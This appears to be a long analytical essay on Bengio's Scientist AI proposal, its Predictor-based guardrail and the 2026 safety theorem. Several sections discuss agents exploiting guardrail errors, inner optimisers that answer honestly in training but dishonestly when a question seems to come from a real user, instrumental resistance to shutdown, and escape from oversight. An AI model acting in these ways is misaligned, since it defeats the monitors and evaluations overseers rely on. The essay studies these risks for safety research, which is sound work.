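Both results require that the true theory has a prior above zero and that a computer can calculate each theory's probability given the data. The first condition is more demanding than it looks. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a theory 20 bits long starts at about one in a million. For 95% confidence that the limit holds, the cut-off would have to be below one in 20 million, so even an extremely implausible theory could block an action. A full theory of the world would need far more than 20 bits, so although the guarantee is sound, a system meant to reason about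 everything would probably have to block almost every action.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too large. The best-paying arms were also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety. A hidden pattern of ten binary digits, one of 1,024 possible patterns, determined each arm's average payout. The agent had up to 25 turns per episode, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

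With a very low cut-off, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when the cut-off was high, because the guardrail rejected few actions and usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Intermediate cut-offs did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the theories. This is mildly encouraging for the 2026 design, which gives up the guarantee and uses the average, with a threshold set low to allow for errors. But the test was very favourable to every guardrail, since the truth was always among the 1,024 patterns and the computer could calculate their probabilities exactly.

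The researchers also included a guardrail that used the true pattern, which a guardrail wouldn't normally have. When it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm, the agent still died in a large share of episodes. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would have a 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or 93%, chance of dying. So even perfect estimates don't protect against accumulated risk if the threshold for each action is too high.

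The cautious method does have an advantage over averaging when the records of harm may be unreliable. "This action causes harm" and "this action causes harm that somebody records" predict the same data as long as the recording works, so more data can't show which one the system has learned. Averaging would blend the two, while the cautious guardrail, with a low enough cut-off, would keep both and act on the more worrying forecast.

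### Guarding the agents companies already have

In the near term, Bengio plans for companies to put the Predictor between their existing agents and the outside world. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the harm it would cause, and the scaffold blocks or allows the action. The Predictor doesn't need goals to make this estimate.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio contrasted this with the two kinds of monitor that companies use today. One is a small network trained to recognize harm, which a much more capable agent might outwit. The other is a full-scale language model, which may have hidden goals. Bengio compared it to a prison guard who might be corrupt. Wiblin said that Anthropic, for example, had used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. He thought a monitor built very differently would at least be an independent judge, and Bengio agreed.

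It is unclear how large such a guardrail would have to be. Bengio thinks it needs less computing power than the agent because it specializes in predicting harm. But he agreed with Wiblin that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost, and that the agent could outwit a much less intelligent one.

Accurate forecasts of harm may be hard to get. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports tests of guardrails that use AI forecasts of the results of an agent's actions. The guardrails could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and relying more heavily on the forecasts did not steadily improve safety. The guardrails could also reduce the number of tasks agents completed, and they made agents substantially more expensive to run. The study did not test Bengio's design, and a more accurate Predictor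 might do better.

A harder problem arises if a company trains its agent by reinforcement learning without regard to the guardrail's weaknesses. Every neural network makes mistakes, and the agent could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio and his co-authors listed this risk as an open problem in 2024, and in April 2026 he called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail.

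One remedy he offers is to use the Predictor's estimates of its own reliability to reject any proposal whose risk the Predictor can't estimate well. If the estimated chance of harm was 1%, for example, the scaffold might accept the proposal if the range was 0.5% to 2%, but not if it was 0.1% to 30%. The other is to train the agent and the guardrail together, which is possible only if the same developers control both.

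Bengio described joint training as an advantage of the later system, in which the Predictor itself becomes the agent, but the written summary of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), lists it as an advantage of the near-term guardrail. When a company adds a guardrail to an agent it has already trained, the contest between the two remains. This is a good reason to supplement the Predictor with other controls at least partly independent of it, as *AI Safety* advises.

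### From predicting to acting

Wiblin had understood Scientist AI as a system designed to be unable to act. When he asked whether this was a core part of the idea, Bengio said the impression came partly from the way he had explained it, "which could have been better". He had focused on showing that predictors without hidden goals could serve as safe oracles, while companies and their customers wanted agents.

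In a comment on 80000_Hours' summary, Linch argued that an oracle might not be enough. In a war, an army whose AI fires on its own would have a structural advantage over an army that only asks its AI where to aim. A business run by AI agents might have a similar advantage over one that only takes AI advice.

Turning the Predictor into an agent is simple in principle. For each of several possible actions, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability that the action will both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a safety condition. It uses these probabilities to choose an action, carries it out, adds what happened to the context, and queries again. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls this explicit agency, because engineers have put the system in a visible loop that keeps it working until the task is done. The paper distinguishes this from implicit agency, which is hidden inside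 the network.

Suppose a factory asks such an agent to cut its electricity bill. The table gives invented estimates for three actions. If the agent does nothing, the chance of an injury is 0.1%. For simplicity, success and injury are independent.

| Action | Chance of cutting the bill | Chance of an injury | Chance of cutting the bill without an injury | Rise in log-odds of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
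| Dim the lights | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 0 |
| Run the machines at night | 70% | 0.2% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Turn off the ventilation | 95% | 20% | 76% | 5.5 |

If the scaffold chose the action most likely to meet both conditions, it would turn off the ventilation. In that calculation, an injury counts as no worse than a high electricity bill, so the agent still needs the guardrail as a separate limit. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail rules out turning off the ventilation, and the scaffold runs the machines at night.

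Asking the network about every possible action would take too long, so Bengio would also have it learn a policy, which proposes suitable actions directly. It would learn the policy from records of what agents of any kind did and what happened next. He said the policy concerns the probability of actions, while the guardrail concerns the probability of harm. This could mean that the policy answers a question such as "given that the bill fell and nobody was hurt, what did the agent do?" The answer would still be a prediction, and the user would supply the goal as part of the question.

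Bengio also called the method closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to choose actions. But a month earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues, who include Bengio, had written that consequence-invariance rules out training the estimator for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning". Perhaps the policy can learn from consequences without affecting the estimates of harm, but that is less obvious when both are in the same network. Bengio said that a modified form of training would preserve the guarantees.

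The mathematics behind that claim does not seem to be public. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no paper on the agentic version, though the page was incomplete and also omitted the 2026 safety paper. For now, the agentic extension rests on Bengio's description in an interview.

### Does training them together end the contest?

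Bengio argues that an outside agent may have learned to get past the guardrail, whereas his developers would train the policy and the guardrail as one network. They could avoid optimizing the policy too hard when the guardrail is unsure of its estimates. The policy would then have no training incentive to find the guardrail's mistakes.

That would be a real improvement, but a system can end up relying on mistakes even without such an incentive. Suppose each of 1,000 possible actions has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the guardrail correctly rejects 990 of them but wrongly estimates the risk of the other 10 at below 1%. It is wrong about only 1% of the actions, but those are the only ones it allows, so every action the agent takes will be one whose risk the guardrail underestimated. This matters more when the agent considers more actions. Bengio's uncertainty estimates would help if they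 showed that the network's risk estimates were unreliable in those 10 cases.

Because the policy and the guardrail share a network, they also share its errors. If the network wrongly predicts that a factory can do without ventilation, the policy will propose turning the ventilation off and the guardrail will allow it, whereas an independent monitor might have blocked it. The near-term guardrail is therefore useful partly because it is independent of the agent. The later design gives up much of that independence to end the contest between agent and guardrail. A company could also keep a separate monitor, at extra cost.

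### When the truthful answer is a dangerous plan

Critics have objected that a system that never acts could still cause a catastrophe by answering questions. For example, somebody could ask how to cure cancer, and the best answer could be a plan that includes building a powerful AI agent to do the research. The answer would be honest and the system would have no goals, but people could follow the plan and lose control of the agent.

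The Predictor can't answer that question directly, because it only assigns probabilities to statements. A user or the Explainer would have to propose plans, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each was to work. But this offers little protection, since "build an agent and ask it" is an easy plan to think of, and the Predictor might truthfully give it the highest chance of success.

The better reply is that the scaffold would also use the Predictor to estimate what would happen if it released the plan. A Predictor that modeled people and AI well enough would predict that people would build the agent and that it would be dangerous. If the designers had counted loss of control as a harm, the guardrail would withhold the plan. The scaffold could still release a less dangerous plan, even one less likely to succeed.

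This reply works best when the plan is new and the danger would otherwise be small. If companies are already building such agents, the rule has much less effect, because it measures only the risk the answer adds. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% without the answer and 10.3% with it. The log-odds rise by only about 0.03, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would release the plan. Many answers that each make an existing race slightly worse could pass this way unless the system also had a limit on their combined risk.

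An honest Predictor could also warn people. In the comments under 80000_Hours' summary, Linch understood Bengio to hope that people could ask it whether a particular method of keeping AI under control would end in disaster, and get a probability such as 88.5%. Linch was sceptical of the overall strategy, but would be optimistic in a world where people used such a system and restrained more dangerous approaches. MichaelDickens expected only a few people to ask the question and heed the answer, while many would ask how to build superintelligence and others would ignore the warning in order to build it before reckless people did. The guardrail could block help with the plans, but it couldn't make anyone act on the warning, and people who deliberately misuse the system could remove the guardrail.

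### Is it still safer than an ordinary agent?

Wiblin raised the concern that the oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent. Anyone could ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve a goal, choose the one most likely to succeed, and have the kind of agent Scientist AI was supposed to replace.

The factory's agent again has an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off. It is more likely to cut the bill if it keeps running all year, so a scaffold that selects actions only by their chance of success will favour those that keep the agent running, even though the network has no hidden drive.

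The difference is that people could see it happening, because the goal would be written in the scaffold and an auditor could ask the Predictor whether a proposed action would make the system harder to switch off. Today's agents may give a misleading answer to such a question, but an honest Predictor would have no reason to. Bengio and colleagues give escape from human oversight as an example of a harm that designers might specify. The guardrail could then block such an action even if it helped with the task.

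But an agent built this way depends much more on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues could accept an imperfect definition for a Predictor because nothing in its training rewards exploiting the flaws. An agent, however, searches for actions that achieve its goal, and if the definition covers injuries to staff but not damage to a neighbour's property, it will treat that damage as acceptable. Reading ambiguous phrases broadly would prevent some of these failures, but it can't add a harm that the designers never mentioned. The agent would probably be safer than one with goals that nobody can inspect, but its designers would have to write a definition of harm that withstands optimization, a problem that Bengio and colleagues set aside for the Predictor.

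## What does the 2026 safety theorem prove?

The guardrail gets its estimates of harm from the Predictor, so it works only if those estimates are good. Fornasiere and colleagues see little danger at the start of training or at its ideal endpoint. A network with random starting connections has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The posterior, which training aims to match, has no goals either. The researchers see the difficulty in between, where a network may be capable but not yet honest. No real network will match the posterior exactly, so any Predictor that developers release will be at some point between the two.

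Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper covers this middle stretch by giving an upper limit on the chance that training has produced a dangerous Predictor. When LawZero announced the paper on 2 July 2026, it said the paper showed that this chance is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. But the theorem gives no number for the limit, which is the product of two unknown quantities. The argument that this product is small is separate and much less formal.

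### When a Predictor counts as dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. They then compare the chance of H over the whole deployment with the chance if the system never answered anything. The residual risk of a Predictor Q is the rise in log-odds:

a(Q) = logit P<sub>n</sub>(H | the system answers, using Q and its guardrail) − logit P<sub>n</sub>(H | the system never answers)

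If the log-odds fall, the risk counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than A<sub>safe</sub>, the limit the designers set for the whole deployment. If the chance of H is 1% when the system stays silent and the designers will tolerate 2%, a Predictor that raises it to 1.5% is not dangerous in this sense, but one that raises it to 3% is.

This definition concerns what a Predictor would cause, not whether it has goals, so it avoids an objection to the earlier proposal. Commenting on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, Raymond D pointed out that an AI trained to classify chess moves by quality would become an agent as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". The theorem doesn't depend on whether a network is "really" an agent, which may have no clear answer.

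A drawback of the definition is that it uses the posterior P<sub>n</sub> to assess harm. If nothing in the training data suggests that a compound is poisonous, the posterior will assign a low probability of harm to releasing the recipe, and a Predictor that releases it will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

### The bound and its proof

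Training is partly random because the network's connections start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and the updates are noisy. If developers repeated training many times, they would get different Predictors. ν<sub>t</sub> (the Greek letter nu) is the distribution of these Predictors after t steps of training, and ν<sub>0</sub> is the distribution at the start. The theorem limits ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous), the share of training runs whose Predictor is dangerous at step t.

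The proof sorts Predictors into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training error, so that it compares a trained network only with random networks that happen to be about as accurate. Without the bands, it would have to compare trained networks with random networks in general, which differ from them in almost every way.

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the start. C<sub>bad</sub> is the most by which training can multiply that share. For every band B and every step t,

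ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous | B) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × ν<sub>0</sub>(dangerous | B)

The theorem is then

ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

To prove it, take the dangerous share in each band after t steps, weight it by the share of runs in that band, and add up:

ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous) = Σ<sub>B</sub> ν<sub>t</sub>(dangerous | B) × ν<sub>t</sub>(B)

≤ Σ<sub>B</sub> C<sub>bad</sub> × ν<sub>0</sub>(dangerous | B) × ν<sub>t</sub>(B)

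≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> × Σ<sub>B</sub> ν<sub>t</sub>(B) = C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The second line uses the definition of C<sub>bad</sub>, and the third uses the definition of R<sub>shell</sub>. The last sum is 1 because every run is in some band. The proof also assumes that training can't reach any kind of Predictor that had zero chance of appearing at the start.

Here is an invented case with three bands.

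| Training error | Dangerous at the start, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Multiplied by | Share of trained runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 2 | 30% |
| Low | 2 | 10 | 5 | 60% |

R<sub>shell</sub> is 4 in a million and C<sub>bad</sub> is 5, so at most 20 runs in a million should be dangerous. The actual figure is 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 10, or 8.7 in a million. The limit is higher because it combines the highest starting share with the largest multiplier, and these come from different bands.

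The proof is correct, but it's a few lines of routine algebra, and Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once its premise is granted. The premise is only that C<sub>bad</sub> is finite. If R<sub>shell</sub> is one in a thousand and C<sub>bad</sub> is 5,000, the theorem still holds, but it shows only that a probability is at most 5, which is true of any probability. The bound is therefore informative only when the product of the two factors is less than 1.

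The bound is also not the chance of a disaster, because a dangerous Predictor might do no harm and one that isn't dangerous may still add some risk, up to A<sub>safe</sub>. If the designers lower A<sub>safe</sub> to allow less risk, more Predictors count as dangerous, and R<sub>shell</sub> will usually rise.

### Why both factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. To cause one, a Predictor would have to misjudge many dangerous answers as safe, in a pattern that advances a single plan. A Predictor that was wrong about nearly everything would have a high training error and fall in a different band. Predictors with the same overall error can be wrong in countless ways, almost none of which would advance any particular plan, so Bengio and colleagues expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny.

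Their illustration is a mental-health chatbot with a Predictor as its guardrail. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of a number of initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the guardrail would have to approve one damaging reply after another. Suppose it takes 100 such replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 mistakes in all, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that would make all of them is

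0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>

For comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that C<sub>bad</sub> is small because of consequence-invariance, the rule that a Predictor must not be trained for the effects of its answers. Reinforcement learning could multiply the dangerous share enormously if dangerous Predictors earned more reward. Under consequence-invariance, nothing in training makes the harm a goal. Training still favours some Predictors over others in the same band, because of ordinary features such as how steeply the error changes when the connections change. It could favour the dangerous ones only if those features happened to correlate with being dangerous. Bengio and colleagues think the two are unlikely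 to correlate strongly.

### One flaw can cause 10,000 mistakes

The weak point is whether the mistakes are independent. Knowing that 1% of Predictors make each mistake, we can infer almost nothing about how many make all of them. The fraction is 10<sup>−20,000</sup> if the mistakes are independent, but 1% if the same Predictors make every one. The theorem is valid in both cases but would be reassuring only in the first.

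The mistakes will probably go together, because one network makes all the estimates. It has to use much the same internal machinery each time it judges whether a reply will harm a lonely user. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it consistently underestimate harm, badly enough to be dangerous. The share can't be below one in a million in every band, so R<sub>shell</sub> is at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, however many mistakes the harm requires. If C<sub>bad</sub> is a million, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

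A C<sub>bad</sub> of a million is only about 20 doublings. The dangerous share would reach that over 100,000 training steps if it grew by 0.014% per step.

Not every flaw of this kind would be dangerous. If a flaw lowered the log-odds of harm equally for releasing an answer and for withholding it, the difference between the two would stay the same, and the guardrail would still withhold the answer about the toxin.

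A more worrying flaw would be to ignore the difference between the two questions. A Predictor that hadn't learned that its own answers affect people would give the same estimate of harm both times, so the rise would be zero and the guardrail would release everything. Such a Predictor could be excellent at chemistry and have no goals, yet this one gap in its understanding would produce all 10,000 mistakes. This also suggests how C<sub>bad</sub> could become large without any reward for harm. If networks learn common and simple patterns first, and the effects of their own answers late, then trained networks may have this gap at some stage far more often than random networks with the same error.

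Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring training to give real weight to questions about harm, including every question whose answer could affect H. A Predictor with the flaw would get these questions wrong, which would raise its training error. But the total error is a weighted sum, so good answers elsewhere can offset the wrong ones. Suppose questions about harm get 1% of the weight. A Predictor with an average error of 0.5 on those questions and none on the others has a total error of 0.005. A Predictor with no error on questions about harm and an average error of about 0.00505 on the others has the same total error, so both are in the same band.

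As training continues, though, the total may fall below 0.005, which would rule out the first Predictor. This seems a better reason for hope than the rarity of coincidences, because it also works against shared flaws. It works less well against narrow flaws. A flaw that affected only one in 10,000 questions about harm would add 0.0000005 to the total, which developers could easily miss.

### The geometric version

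An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the bare product with a more detailed estimate for each band. In slightly simplified notation, the share of dangerous Predictors in a band after training is at most

exp(K<sub>train</sub> + K<sub>start</sub> + ln N − dΨ)

The last term makes dangerous Predictors rare, and the other three make them more common.

To see where the last term comes from, picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow that starts at the posterior. The arrow lives in a space with d dimensions, one for each question the Predictor could be asked. All Predictors in a band have roughly the same total error, so their arrows are equally long. In the simplest version, the arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm, and a Predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of the arrow's squared length lies in those. On average, the share is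 only m/d. A standard result limits the proportion of arrows that reach v:

exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d))

If 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm, as in the chatbot example, the average share is 1%. If a dangerous Predictor needs a share of 2%, then dΨ, which here equals (d/2) × D, is about 1,957, and the proportion is at most 10<sup>−850</sup>.

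N is the number of different patterns of mistakes that would lead to the harm. It matters because an agent can try again. For a single user of the chatbot, if the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 particular replies, the independent estimate is 10<sup>−200</sup>. If the chatbot can try 1,000 replies and any 100 will do, there are about 10<sup>140</sup> ways to choose them, so the estimate can rise to about 10<sup>−60</sup>, which is still negligible.

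K<sub>train</sub> measures how much the features that influence training reveal about which Predictors are dangerous. K<sub>start</sub> measures how much more common dangerous Predictors are among real starting networks than among arrows pointing in random directions.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the rarity to the high dimension of the space. The number of possible questions is astronomical, and they expect K<sub>train</sub> and ln N to grow only with m. But the size of d may matter less than it appears. If the Predictor has to be wrong by a certain amount on each of the 10,000 questions, adding more questions makes those errors a smaller share of the total. With a billion questions instead of a million and the same average error on those 10,000, v would be 0.002% instead of 2%. The proportion would be at most 10<sup>−839</sup>, so a thousand times as many questions would make no real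 difference. Written as a power of e, this bound has an exponent about a fifth the size of m. If K<sub>train</sub> were also a fifth of m, or a little more, it would cancel the whole effect.

Accuracy does help here. If the errors needed for harm had 100 times the average squared size instead of twice, dΨ would be about 1.8 million. That fits LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, at least for Predictors whose errors point in random directions.

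Those of real networks don't, because the same connections produce all the answers. In the appendix, Bengio and colleagues warn that the exponent can collapse if the harmful errors line up with directions in which many networks lie. In the example, if one Predictor in a million were dangerous at the start, K<sub>start</sub> and ln N would add up to at least 1,943, almost enough to cancel the 1,957. So the geometry expresses the objection about shared flaws as a quantity but doesn't answer it, and nobody has yet estimated that quantity for a real network.

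The paper gives one reason why K<sub>start</sub> might be favourable, but it applies to a guardrail that checks a single estimate, and the theorem's guardrail checks the difference between two. The reason is that developers can start the network with estimates near 50%, whereas missing a hazard requires an estimate that is much too low. If both of the theorem's estimates are near 50%, however, the difference is close to zero and the guardrail lets the answer through.

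### Goals that arise inside the network

Researchers have long worried that training could produce an inner optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the one that training rewarded. Evolution, for example, selected people for having descendants, yet people invented contraception. An inner optimiser in the Predictor might give accurate answers while that served its goal, then misjudge harm when an accurate answer mattered.

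Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem already covers such a network. It counts a Predictor as dangerous because of its effects, whether they come from an inner goal, an ordinary error or a misreading of the data. To do damage, the network would have to reveal its goal in explanations that users can read, or make a long series of coordinated mistakes about harm. They argue that such mistakes would raise its training error and that Predictors that make them are rare in any band. The network would also have to coordinate the mistakes without memory between questions.

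The reply is right about what the theorem covers, but an inner optimiser is the clearest case in which mistakes would not be independent, because one goal could produce all 10,000. How rare such networks are therefore depends mostly on how often such a goal arises, rather than on how many mistakes it would cause. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think that training wouldn't reward a goal for its effects on the world, which is an advantage over current methods, but they have no estimate of how often one would arise by accident.

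The point about training error is also weaker against a network that errs selectively. The Predictor always gives the same answer to an identical question, so any question it answered honestly in training will get the same honest answer after release. But training can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. If something in a question's wording or context indicated that it came from a real user, such as a date after the training data ended, the network could answer dishonestly only on such questions, and its measured error would stay low.

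Bengio and colleagues point out that if the data suggested a malicious agent was secretly at work in the world, the posterior could include a theory about that agent without becoming malicious itself, just as a detective can have a theory about a murderer. If the Predictor gave that theory substantial weight, it would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. The Predictor would be dangerous only if it then understated the harm.

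*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the 2021 paper on imitation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, offers a different way to limit what inner optimisers can do. The learner considers many models and requests help from a person whenever the plausible ones give different probabilities. A bad model can then do little on its own, as long as a good one is also plausible. The 2026 theorem concerns a single Predictor, so there is no second model to compare it with. Developers could train several Predictors from different random starts and withhold any answer on which they differed. That would probably catch a flaw found in one network in a million, but not one that training produces nearly every time.

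In a July blog post, LawZero wrote that "SAI training does not produce a schemer" (SAI stands for Scientist AI). That claim is stronger than the theorem, which only limits a probability in terms of two unknown factors. LawZero mentions the safety result only briefly in the post and acknowledges that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

### The simpler result in the limit

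Readers who doubt that C<sub>bad</sub> is small have a fallback in another appendix. Suppose that with enough training the Predictor comes as close as you like to the posterior. Its guardrail will then make nearly the same decisions as a guardrail that uses the posterior itself, so the residual risk approaches that of a perfect Predictor:

a(Q<sub>t</sub>) → a(P<sub>n</sub>) ≤ A<sub>safe</sub>

This works without loss bands or any claim about how rare dangerous Predictors are, but only if the accuracy argument holds for the questions that matter for harm, which may be unusual. It also doesn't show how much training is enough, so developers couldn't use it to decide whether a particular Predictor was ready.

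The inequality on the right assumes that the small risks of many answers do not add up to more than A<sub>safe</sub>. If they did, the main theorem would have the same problem, because even Predictors very close to the posterior would be dangerous. Nearly every Predictor in the lowest bands could then be dangerous, which would put R<sub>shell</sub> close to 1. Better training would make this worse by moving more runs into those bands.

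### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns harm from a Predictor's own errors during ordinary use. LawZero says the case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. One-off mistakes are excluded because the argument for a small R<sub>shell</sub> assumes that harm requires many errors. If one wrong answer about a virus could start a pandemic, dangerous Predictors might be fairly common in every band.

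The paper also leaves out attacks, such as searching for questions that fool the Predictor or tampering with the training data or the software that labels it. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to give some protection but do not claim a guarantee. They also set aside the possibility that someone chooses the prior or the data so that an honest posterior leads to harm, and the case of several Predictors that influence one another. They leave corrections for limited data and computing power to later work, along with the problem of knowledge that the network holds but cannot put into words.

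The argument assumes that the Predictor starts as a randomly initialised network, not as a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues regard experiments that adapt an existing model as possible evidence that the approach is comparatively safe, but not as cases that the argument covers. The theorem would still formally hold for an adapted model, because it allows any starting distribution. But a language model may already have picked up goals from human text, so there would be no reason to think that dangerous Predictors were rare at the start. Starting from scratch is more expensive, so the first Scientist AIs are likely to be adapted from existing models, for which the argument gives little assurance.

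### How the claim could be refuted

Bengio told Wiblin that once the theory paper was out, people could look at the conditions and decide "whether they buy the math". As of early December 2026, no outside researcher seems to have published a technical review of the theorem. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the general proposal. It argued that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that if it did succeed, it would have the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. The post predates the theorem, so it doesn't assess the proof or its premises.

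The 2026 paper proposes a way to test the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small. Researchers would randomly initialize many networks, train many of them independently, and sort them all into narrow bands by loss. They would then search hard for dangerous Predictors, especially in the bands where trained networks collect. If they found many in one band, the claim would be in serious doubt.

In a second test, researchers would take Predictors with the same error and check whether the features that guide training, such as the size of the updates, predict which ones are dangerous. If the link is strong, training could concentrate on the dangerous ones, and K<sub>train</sub> might be large.

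Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can refute the claim more easily than they can support it. If researchers trained 1,000 Predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous share was below about 0.3%. That would be useful, but 0.3% is far from "extremely small" when the harm is people losing control of AI.

Measuring R<sub>shell</sub> itself is harder still, because it depends on random networks that happen to be accurate, which are extremely rare. If a random network answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions as if by tossing coins, its chance of getting at least 900 right would be about 10<sup>−161</sup>. Nobody will find one by sampling, let alone enough of them to count how many are dangerous. The paper suggests borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at very low energies, and using a form of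 training with added noise that explores a band more evenly. According to the paper, however, such probes cannot certify the claim on their own.

Another obstacle is that the definition of a dangerous Predictor refers to the posterior, which no computer can calculate for the real world. Researchers would need a stand-in, such as a small artificial world with a few hundred statements, a simple guardrail and a harm that takes several wrong answers to bring about. A computer could calculate the posterior exactly in that world, and small networks need so little compute that researchers could train thousands of them. The obvious first question would be whether mistakes about harm occur singly or all at once.

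## What has been built and tested, and could it arrive in time?

Nobody seems to have tried such an experiment in a small artificial world yet. As of early December 2026, LawZero had not published results from a trained Scientist AI of any size. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues give no finished algorithm for contextualization and report no experiments. They leave it to future work to check the main working parts of the design: whether contextualization succeeds, whether the network understands factual statements as intended, and whether it can approximate the posterior efficiently.

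In late November, the papers on LawZero's *Research* page included a non-technical overview, the 2025 proposal and a study of ordinary language models, but none about a trained Scientist AI. The list is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that no trained version exists.

LawZero is trying to build one. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. When Patriquin (2026) visited its offices in July for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero had not decided what it would eventually sell. Its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. A vice-president said it might then build its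 methods into the models of companies such as Cohere, or produce a rival to ChatGPT.

### Two ways to build a first version

Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours in April. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on contextualized data, then compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same text. The comparison would be fair, although the models would be too small to compete commercially.

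In the other, LawZero would take a larger open model that has only been pretrained and continue training it with the new objective and data. This fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch. Bengio hopes honesty will improve steadily with more fine-tuning while ability stays level.

Fine-tuning gives up the mathematical guarantees, partly because the safety argument assumes a random starting network. It also breaks the requirement to train only on contextualized data, since the open model was already trained on trillions of words without that context. From that training, the model has learned to treat a sentence like "the tea lowers blood pressure" as something people write. Fine-tuning might teach it what the factual form means, or might only teach it to produce what a careful expert would write.

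Small models trained from scratch avoid these problems, but they may not understand language well enough for the guarantees to hold. Bengio and colleagues say the guarantees depend on enough contextualized data for the network to gain that understanding. Bengio could therefore reasonably blame a small model's poor results on its size, while a critic could reasonably attribute a fine-tuned model's good results to the model it started from.

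Either way, the data needs labels. Wiblin suggested using existing language models to record who said what and when, and to pick out a conservative set of verified facts. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan". He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That seems right if the errors are scattered. But a language model could make the same mistake throughout the data, such as treating official statements as facts, and the Predictor could not correct it later.

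The first kind of experiment should be affordable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. For a network with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that is

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations

If one chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the computing costs about $200,000. Labelling the data with a second model of the same size might add two-thirds of that. Even if the new objective needed ten times as much computing as ordinary training, the total would be about $2 million. LawZero would need many such runs, but it had raised many times that amount by April. The shortage of results is therefore probably due more to engineering, and to how much of the method remains unspecified, than to the price of computing.

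### Measuring the result

LawZero found a measurement problem in its early experiments. Bengio said most open models' benchmark scores fall after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects their developers fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a reasoning test, and 74% after LawZero fine-tunes it. It may have become worse at reasoning, or it may have lost habits that helped only on that test. LawZero could fine-tune a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text. If that copy scored 75%, only one of the six lost points would be due to the Scientist AI method.

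Honesty is harder to measure fairly. Many tests of deception give a model a role and watch for lies or harmful actions, as Anthropic did in its blackmail experiment. A system that only returns probabilities can't send a threatening email, so it would get a perfect score on that test even if its probabilities were slanted. A better test would use the new system and an ordinary model as guardrails for the same agent. Researchers could set each to block 1% of harmless actions, then count the harmful ones it missed. This would also be closer to the first use LawZero has in mind.

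### The nearest experiments

Researchers have built small versions of some of the parts. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others as an early implementation of training a network towards a Bayesian posterior. The network learned to sample possible diagrams of which variables cause which, according to how probable each one was given the data.

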